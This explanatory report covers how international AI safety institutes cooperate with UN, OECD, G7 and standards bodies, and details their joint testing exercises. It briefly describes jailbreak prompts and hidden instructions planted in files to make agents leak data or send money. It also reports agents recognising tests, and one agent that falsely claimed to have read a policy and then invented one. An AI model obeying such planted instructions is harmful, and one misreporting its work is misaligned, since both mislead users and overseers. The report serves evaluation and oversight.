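# How technical AI safety networks work with international AI policy bodies

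## Who are the technical safety networks and the international bodies, and what can each decide?

Technical AI safety networks are groups of institutions and researchers who test advanced AI models, study their risks, and share methods and results across borders. A multilateral body is an organisation or forum through which several governments act together, such as the United Nations (UN), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the G7 group of large industrial democracies. Network members can find out how a model behaves, and governments in the multilateral bodies can agree on how to respond, though they can seldom make a company comply. Since 2023, the networks and multilateral bodies have set up regular channels for exchanging evidence, test methods and advice.

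Most of that exchange concerns frontier AI. Governments adopted this term in November 2023, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models at the time. A frontier model of 2023 would therefore not count as one now. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how safely it behaves. A system here is a model plus the software, tools and instructions around it.

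### The technical side

AI safety institutes are government-backed offices that test advanced AI models and study their risks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, places the British, American and Japanese institutes in a first wave, and says the British one has had more access to unreleased models than any other independent body. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI's job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating both American and "adversary" systems, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

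The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links ten of these offices and their equivalents. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the membership was unchanged in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. A country can have an institute without belonging to the Network. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) counts India among the countries with an institute, but India is not a member, and neither is China. Germany takes part only through the EU. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026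 to create an institute on the British model, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

Capacity varies widely across the Network. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, described the British institute in late 2025 as the only well-resourced one. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported that Australia, a member from the start, had only just created a dedicated institute when it signed a cooperation agreement with Britain in 2026. The members can agree on methods and run joint testing exercises, in which several of them design, run or score an evaluation together. Their agreements do not bind developers.

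Independent, or third-party, evaluators test models and belong to neither the developer nor a government. The Network wrote its first best-practice guidance, completed in July 2026, largely for them. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's full ability before concluding that it can't do something. These evaluators can publish their findings, but their access is limited to publicly released models and whatever else a developer grants.

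Academic groups mostly assess evidence that others have produced. The largest effort is the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI that governments requested at Bletchley. About 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its reviewers, along with civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

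Companies take part in both nonprofit forums and government-run consortia. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded in 2016, has more than 150 partners from several sectors. NIST runs an AI consortium of more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). One of the consortium's task groups prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST submits to the private-sector bodies that write the final ones. Participants can therefore contribute to standards, but they cannot adopt one on their own.

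### The policy side

The UN has the widest membership, with 193 states. In August 2025 its General Assembly passed a resolution creating two AI bodies, neither of which can make law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence for member states without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI governance. Part of the case for both bodies was that many countries had been left out of international work on AI. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had not taken part in any influential international process on AI.

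The OECD works by making recommendations. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI made it the first intergovernmental body to secure an agreement specifically about AI, according to Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. Britain and other governments founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to connect AI theory with practice. The OECD hosted its secretariat from the beginning, and the two later formed an integrated partnership. The OECD also does work for the G7, whose members agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. It runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations report how they apply the code.

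The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced what Rachovitsa calls the first treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and affects developers only through what those states then do.

Standards bodies write technical documents on how to do or measure something. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) do this worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the relevant law.

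| Body | Mandate | Membership | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Share test methods, run joint tests | Nine countries and the EU | None |
| Independent evaluators, company forums | Test models, share practice | Private and nonprofit organisations | None, apart from contracts |
| International AI Safety Report | Assess evidence | Experts, with an advisory panel from governments | None |
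| UN Scientific Panel | Assess evidence | 40 experts | None |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss governance | 193 UN states and other participants | None |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Recommend principles, collect reports | Participating governments | Recommendations only |
| G7 | Agree common policy, including a code of conduct | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Voluntary for companies |
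| AI summits | Issue political declarations | Differs from summit to summit | Political commitment |
| Council of Europe | Negotiate treaties | European states; some others may join the AI treaty | Binds states that ratify |
| ISO/IEC | Write global standards | National standards bodies and committees | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them |
| CEN-CENELEC | Write European standards | European standards bodies and committees | Voluntary; presumption of conformity once cited |

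The EU is hard to place in such a table because it belongs to the Network but also passes laws. Its AI Act binds developers that put models on the European market.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, discussed model testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants in that discussion.

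The same eleven governments signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) at the second summit in May, declaring a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The Network therefore grew out of the smaller Bletchley meeting rather than the wider declaration, which partly explains why it has so few members and why China is outside it.

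The United States launched the Network in San Francisco that November and became its first chair. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy, which had both signed in Seoul, were no longer on the list of members, while Kenya had joined. Members signed a mission statement that covered research, testing, guidance on interpreting test results, and including more countries in safety science. They also reviewed a first joint test and, with several nonprofits, announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024).

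The summits then covered a wider range of subjects. Much of the final statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was about energy use, jobs and public-interest AI. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

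Both came back for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series and the first in a developing country. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had endorsed its declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That breadth came with weaker wording. In Paris the signatories had at least commended the earlier summits' work on AI safety. The New Delhi declaration, in the version from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but never uses the word "safety", and it calls nearly every initiative "voluntary". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

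The UN started its own track with the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, civil society and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report was on the first day's programme. The UN chose the Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). The Panel's co-chairs are Bengio, of the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

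### Why the Network dropped "safety"

The network took two attempts to change its name. When members met in Vancouver in July 2025, the United States proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and Britain proposed "Security", each matching its own institute's new name. Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, also reported that opposition from some members had blocked the proposal. In San Diego that December, the members settled on "Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became Network Coordinator.

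The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* briefly attributes the name change to the Network's evolving priorities and the need for evaluation science to keep pace with the technology. In *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of South Korea's institute gives much the same reason, though the article also mentions "UK-led calls" to abandon the old label. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's participation in more pointed terms, as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

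Outside observers mostly read the new names as a retreat. A few weeks before the San Diego meeting, Rachovitsa argued that renaming the British and American institutes narrows the subject. In Rachovitsa's reading, security means protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors, while safety covers the full range of intended and unintended harm to people and society. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can verify, finds a separate cause behind each change of name and summit title, but a common direction away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

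*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes furthest, calling the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. The withdrawal matters, since by Rachovitsa's account the United States did not take part in the second and third joint exercises. But "nominal" seems too strong, because CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and seven months later the Network finished guidance that builds on a NIST document. The claim that the British and American institutes now work only on security also looks overstated for the British one. The paper's own description of the UK institute cites tests of whether models can replicate themselves, which is a question about control.

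Finlay (2026) takes a more favorable view of the Network in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calling it one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the summits and urging governments to link it with the UN Scientific Panel. Finlay runs Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI. The Network has the most experienced government testers and the UN Scientific Panel is the most widely representative body of its kind, but the two still work largely apart.

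### Why few of these bodies can compel a developer

International organisations have only the powers that governments give them, and no group of governments has given one the power to inspect an AI model or stop its release. Companies must follow the law where they are based and where they do business, so the power to compel them lies with national governments and the EU. An institute without legal powers depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

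UK AISI evaluates models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In September 2026, news broke that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes this as a request, not an order. Either way, UK AISI, the best-funded testing institute in the world, stood to lose early access to the models it tests. The administration reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. Asked whether the arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed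 about the permanence of any outcome".

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it has no formal means of enforcement. In October, about 400 scientists responded that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

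### Finding, recommendation, standard, law

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a cyberattack, and it refuses in English but complies in Swahili. That result is a finding, which describes what happened but doesn't require anyone to act on it.

If the testers then advise others to check safeguards in several languages, they have made a recommendation, and an evaluator who tests only in English breaks no rule. The Network's members made such a recommendation in February 2026, when they agreed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system.

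ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC could write a standard that settles the details the advice leaves open, such as which languages to include, how many prompts to try in each, who checks the translations and how to score a partial answer. Developers could then compare results on the same terms, and customers could require the test in their contracts, but a developer could still decline to use the standard.

Law turns the expectation into a duty. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them. If the Commission cited the imagined language standard under that Act, developers that followed it would be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Others would have to show compliance in some other way, and a regulator could penalise those that did not.

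Another country might write a different test into its own law, or none. Some laws apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), so the same model can fall under one country's rules and outside another's. Regulatory interoperability is how far compliance work or evidence produced under one country's rules can be used under another's. Officials can improve it modestly with a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Mutual recognition requires more of them, because each jurisdiction agrees to accept the other's tests or certificates.

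## How do national institutes test AI models together, and what have they found?

Before one country can accept another's test results, officials need to know whether two institutes testing the same model would get the same result. The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises that help to answer this question: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual exercise in February 2025 and an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. The models they used are now old. By August 2026, as The Indian Express reported, the British institute was testing agents built on far newer models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The lessons from the joint exercises still apply, though, because the members mainly wanted to learn how translation, prompts, software and scoring change a result, and treated the scores themselves as secondary.

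### The pilot on Llama 3.1 405B

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so each institute could run the same model independently. The institutes used three public benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. One contains school mathematics problems, one tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, and one compares performance in fourteen languages. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but good enough for comparing testing procedures.

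On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the text and in how long they allowed an answer to be. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain.

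The reading test produced a larger gap without any such fault. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 when Britain gave it basic instructions and no examples. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining the instructions and got 82.7. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled prompting, and the British score is closer to what it does when asked plainly, so none of the three is the "correct" score. A government that received only one of them would not know how much the prompt had contributed.

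Only the United States ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the American team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, even for tests in other languages. Members suggested that examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently, and they made language the subject of the next exercise.

### Ten languages and 6,000 translated prompts

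Singapore and Japan led the main part of the multilingual exercise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The members chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards. Another 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

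The institutes translated the English prompts using both software and human translators, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though the institutes translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore then ran the prompts on both models using Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers, marked each response as acceptable or not and noted refusals. Staff at the institutes then scored the same responses in the languages they knew. When a person and the judge model disagreed, the person's score counted.

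Human scorers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses on average and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model is which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

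The judge model disagreed with human scorers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge model accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user claimed to have a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge model marked this acceptable, but the human scorer thought the detailed answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

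Even an accurate translation can change what a prompt tests. Canada's institute scored the Cantonese responses against Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. A prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe that copyright was therefore a lawful request. Such cases matter more because most languages had few scorers and the reported results come from a single run.

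Britain led a separate cybersecurity part of the exercise. Its institute gave Mistral Large the 40 hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark ten times each in English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for either benchmark. It does report that members spent less time than in the pilot working out why their results differed, because they had agreed on prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

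### Testing agents for fraud and data leaks

An AI agent is a model that plans a course of action and carries it out with tools, such as e-mail or a web browser. Testers have to score each step the agent takes as well as its final answer. In the agent exercise, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 156 tasks per language and 132 simulated tools. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and the team reworded some that testers had written for chatbots, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". The institutes translated everything from English into eight languages, with Hindi replacing Cantonese and Malay. Tools were the hardest part to translate because they are code. If a translator changed a person's name in a task but not in the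 matching tool, the tool could fail and lower the agent's score.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else. To pass, the agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the user's request. The remaining tasks were harmless but risky to carry out carelessly, for example because two possible recipients of a message had the same name. An agent could pass that task by asking which one the user meant.

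Singapore ran two models as agents, once in each language, and used two others as judges. Model A, a larger closed model, passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between about 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. In the multilingual exercise, the best results had reached about 99%. The lower results here suggest that safety is harder to maintain in agents, but they don't measure how much harder, because the models and tasks were different.

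These pass rates also mix safety with competence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and on the ambiguous tasks it failed if it couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's analysts found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The analysts expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

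Agents sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, did so while describing the task as an exercise. An agent that treats a test as pretend may behave differently when its actions have real effects, so the members concluded that tasks and tools should be more realistic.

After complaints about the multilingual exercise, the organisers kept the judge models' verdicts apart from the sheets that human scorers used. The judges did worse than before. Model C disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks on average (15% to 36%, depending on the language), and Model D on about 28% (23% to 41%), according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified this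 as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than people. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of risk.

### The cybersecurity tests

The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity part, using two open-source models (E and F). The agents attempted the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark. In both benchmarks, an agent looks for a hidden string of text by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle. The agents had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

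Most changes made little difference. Removing one of the agents' tools or rewording their instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, often by repeating a plan that had already failed. Benchmark difficulty had the largest effect on scores. In the statistical analysis, Model E got worse as temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) rose, but Model F did not. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and the British institute's summary repeats the error.

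The most useful result may be that many failures had nothing to do with the models' ability. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one InterCode task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result. A more capable agent could have worked around most such faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do. The testers found the errors only because they read the transcripts as well as the scores.

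### How large does a difference have to be?

Suppose an agent passes 46% of 156 tasks, which was Model A's average. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks testers could have set, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156), or about 4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the agent's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 54%.

Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English (89 tasks) and 47.4% in Farsi (74 tasks). Both scores are uncertain, so the margin on the difference between them is about 8 × √2, or 11 points. The 9.7-point gap is within that margin, so these totals can't establish that Model A was safer in English. A task-by-task comparison might give a firmer answer, because both languages used the same tasks, but it can't be made from the overall percentages.

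The nine languages also form 36 pairs, and about two of these would be expected to show a "significant" difference by chance even if Model A were equally safe in every language. However, the scores ranged from 33% to 57%, a gap of 24 points, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12. Language or translation quality probably affected the results, but there isn't enough data to rank the languages. To reduce the margin of error on the difference between two languages to 5 points, the institutes would need more than 750 tasks per language.

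This calculation covers only the error from the choice of tasks, and scoring can introduce a larger one. Model C disagreed with the human scorers 23% of the time on average. If it had replaced them and all of its disagreements had been on the lenient side, a true pass rate of 46% would have appeared as 69%.

Differences between institutes can also exceed the sampling margin, as Singapore and South Korea found in a follow-up. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes agents doing routine office work, such as processing refunds or setting up accounts for new staff, with no attacker involved. Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models, for a total of 660 runs. The institutes agreed on the main design but used their own technical set-ups.

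| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, South Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order. But if a regulator required half of all runs to be fully safe, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in South Korea. The scenarios were identical, and the institutes attribute the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the model. For mutual recognition, governments would therefore have to agree on a list of tasks, and either agree on the software and settings too or accept only rankings, not scores.

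The follow-up improved on the scoring of the agent exercise. The institutes gave the judge model between 5 and 15 narrow yes-or-no conditions per task, such as whether an e-mail disclosed a password-like key. In the 10% of runs that people checked, the judge's verdicts differed from theirs 6% to 7% of the time on correctness, but still 18% of the time on safety at both institutes. One common error was to count it as a leak when an agent read sensitive data but disclosed nothing.

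The institutes also recorded when a safety condition never applied. In South Korea's runs, this happened with 82% of the conditions for Model C, which seldom got far enough in a task to leak anything. Without this category, testers could have mistaken Model C's failures for caution. Another agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy but claimed to have read it, then made up a policy and followed it.

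### What the members agree on

After their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, members published eight points of agreement. The earlier example of testing in several languages is one of them. By the others, set out by UK AISI in February 2026, evaluators should:

- state an evaluation's purpose before they begin;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly;
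- check quality, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that policymakers can understand;
- give uncertainty estimates and test under realistic conditions.

Several of these come directly from the joint exercises. The three institutes in the pilot got different reading scores partly because they had not agreed whether to measure best or ordinary performance.

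Members disagreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, and on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. They also had not settled what to test first when money is short, how much to publish when details could help someone misuse a model, or how to test a whole system and not just the model inside it.

Individual institutes have since proposed answers to three of these. According to UK AISI's July 2026 summary, France's institute advises evaluators to start from the decision a result will inform and to run cheap tests first. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues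 for testing whole systems because people use applications and rarely use a model on its own.

The Network (abbreviated NAAIMES) developed the agreed points into detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators first define the ability to be measured and state what the test leaves out. They then look for a suitable benchmark, checking that it is neither too easy nor too hard and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. When comparing models, they keep the scoring the same but may vary the prompts if they want each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

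Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings must use different questions for this than for the final score. Otherwise they fit the test to the model, which NAAIMES describes as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. In a benchmark as small as the agent exercise's, only about 31 to 47 of 156 tasks would remain for the final score, and the margin of error on a 46% result would grow from 8 points to between 14 and 18. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and allows a smaller tuning share for large benchmarks, but offers no solution for small ones.

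During the test, evaluators start with small trial runs, keep full logs, and record the model version, the provider and every setting. They compare a judge model's scores with human scores on a representative sample. Afterwards they report uncertainty and read transcripts for signs that a model cheated, misunderstood the task or recognised that it was being tested. They also check that the provider did not serve a degraded version of the model. Together, these steps would have caught most of the faults that the joint exercises uncovered.

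However, the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks, mainly to measure what a model can do. It excludes tests of safeguards and agents, as well as studies of how a model tends to behave. Of the three joint exercises, only the pilot fits fully within this scope, because the multilingual exercise tested safeguards and the last one tested agents. The guidance also has no separate instructions for testing in several languages, despite the members' agreement in February. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what a government would need most when deciding what to do about a score. Members plan to work on agents next.

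### Who runs the tests

The American institute's role in joint testing shrank with each exercise. It co-led the pilot and was the only institute to run the fourteen-language benchmark. In the multilingual exercise, it contributed input and analysis to the cybersecurity part, but there is no record that it ran a model, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it as a participant. It did not take part in the agent exercise, although the cybersecurity testers used its software to run Cybench. Rachovitsa's account that the United States missed both later exercises is therefore correct about the testing but omits the institute's analysis in the multilingual exercise.

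Its influence on methods has lasted longer. According to NIST, the February points of agreement reflect CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark tests, and the July document refers evaluators to that draft at nearly every step. The July document also recommends a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing test logs.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined how all ten members divided the work. The researchers found no further Network exercise published by October 2026, so their study covers the complete series. For each member, they coded who had authority over design (choosing the harms, tasks and scoring) and who controlled the infrastructure (the computers and access to models). The table gives their totals, counted in exercises.

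| Member | Led all or part | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Kenya is the only member that designed part of an exercise but has no record of running a model in any exercise. In the multilingual exercise, its staff scored the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis. For the agent exercise, they wrote ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. Kenyan staff also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, scored the results, helped analyse the cybersecurity transcripts and co-authored both full reports. Kenya therefore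 influenced what the Network tested and how it understood the results. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and Kenya has no recorded right to repeat the tests.

Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's role in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", their term for work in which outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design. The label seems harsh for the agent exercise, where Kenya added risks of its own choosing and received credit for them. But their underlying point is sound. Although Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, it has no documented computing resources of its own. Nothing in the public record shows that it could test, without help, whether a newer model handles the same ten fraud tasks better.

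Adan and colleagues also note that the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the members with the least control over the scoring tools were often best placed to spot the errors. The earlier multilingual exercise doesn't fit this pattern. Its judge model did worst in Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests, and Kiswahili was among the four languages with disagreement of 5% or less. A shortage of training data in some languages may partly explain the later result, whoever controls the scoring. Adan and colleagues accept that their records can't establish a cause.

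Those records have other gaps. The pilot report names only the three leading institutes, so it doesn't show what the other members did. Leading institutes may also have described their own work more fully than other members' work. "None recorded" means that no report mentions a member running a model, but the member may have run one anyway. The documents also don't show whether Kenya lacked the computers, was never offered access or preferred to specialise in language and task design. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, which suggests money is not the whole explanation.

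Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. They also plan to interview participants about how the members divided the work.

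## How does scientific evidence about AI safety reach governments?

Ministers are more likely to see a scientific assessment than the transcripts of a joint testing exercise. In an assessment, experts collect the results of many studies and judge how strong the evidence from each one is. Two groups write such assessments of AI for governments around the world: the UN Scientific Panel and the team behind the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both, and neither recommends policy. They differ mainly in how much say governments have over the text.

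### Who controls the text

The table shows the steps from request to delivery for both AI assessments and for those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). UN advisers used the IPCC as their model when they first proposed an AI panel, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The AI entries are based on the procedures described in the second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and in the July preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

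| Stage | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | Member governments |
| Who picks the authors | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writing team | General Assembly appoints 40 experts after an open call | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects |
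| Who reviews drafts | Outside specialists, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | The Panel's own members; the UN has no right of approval | Outside experts and governments |
| Who has the last word | The chair and writing team | The Panel, by broad consensus | Governments, which approve the summary line by line |
| Which meeting receives it | AI summits | Global Dialogue | UN climate conferences |

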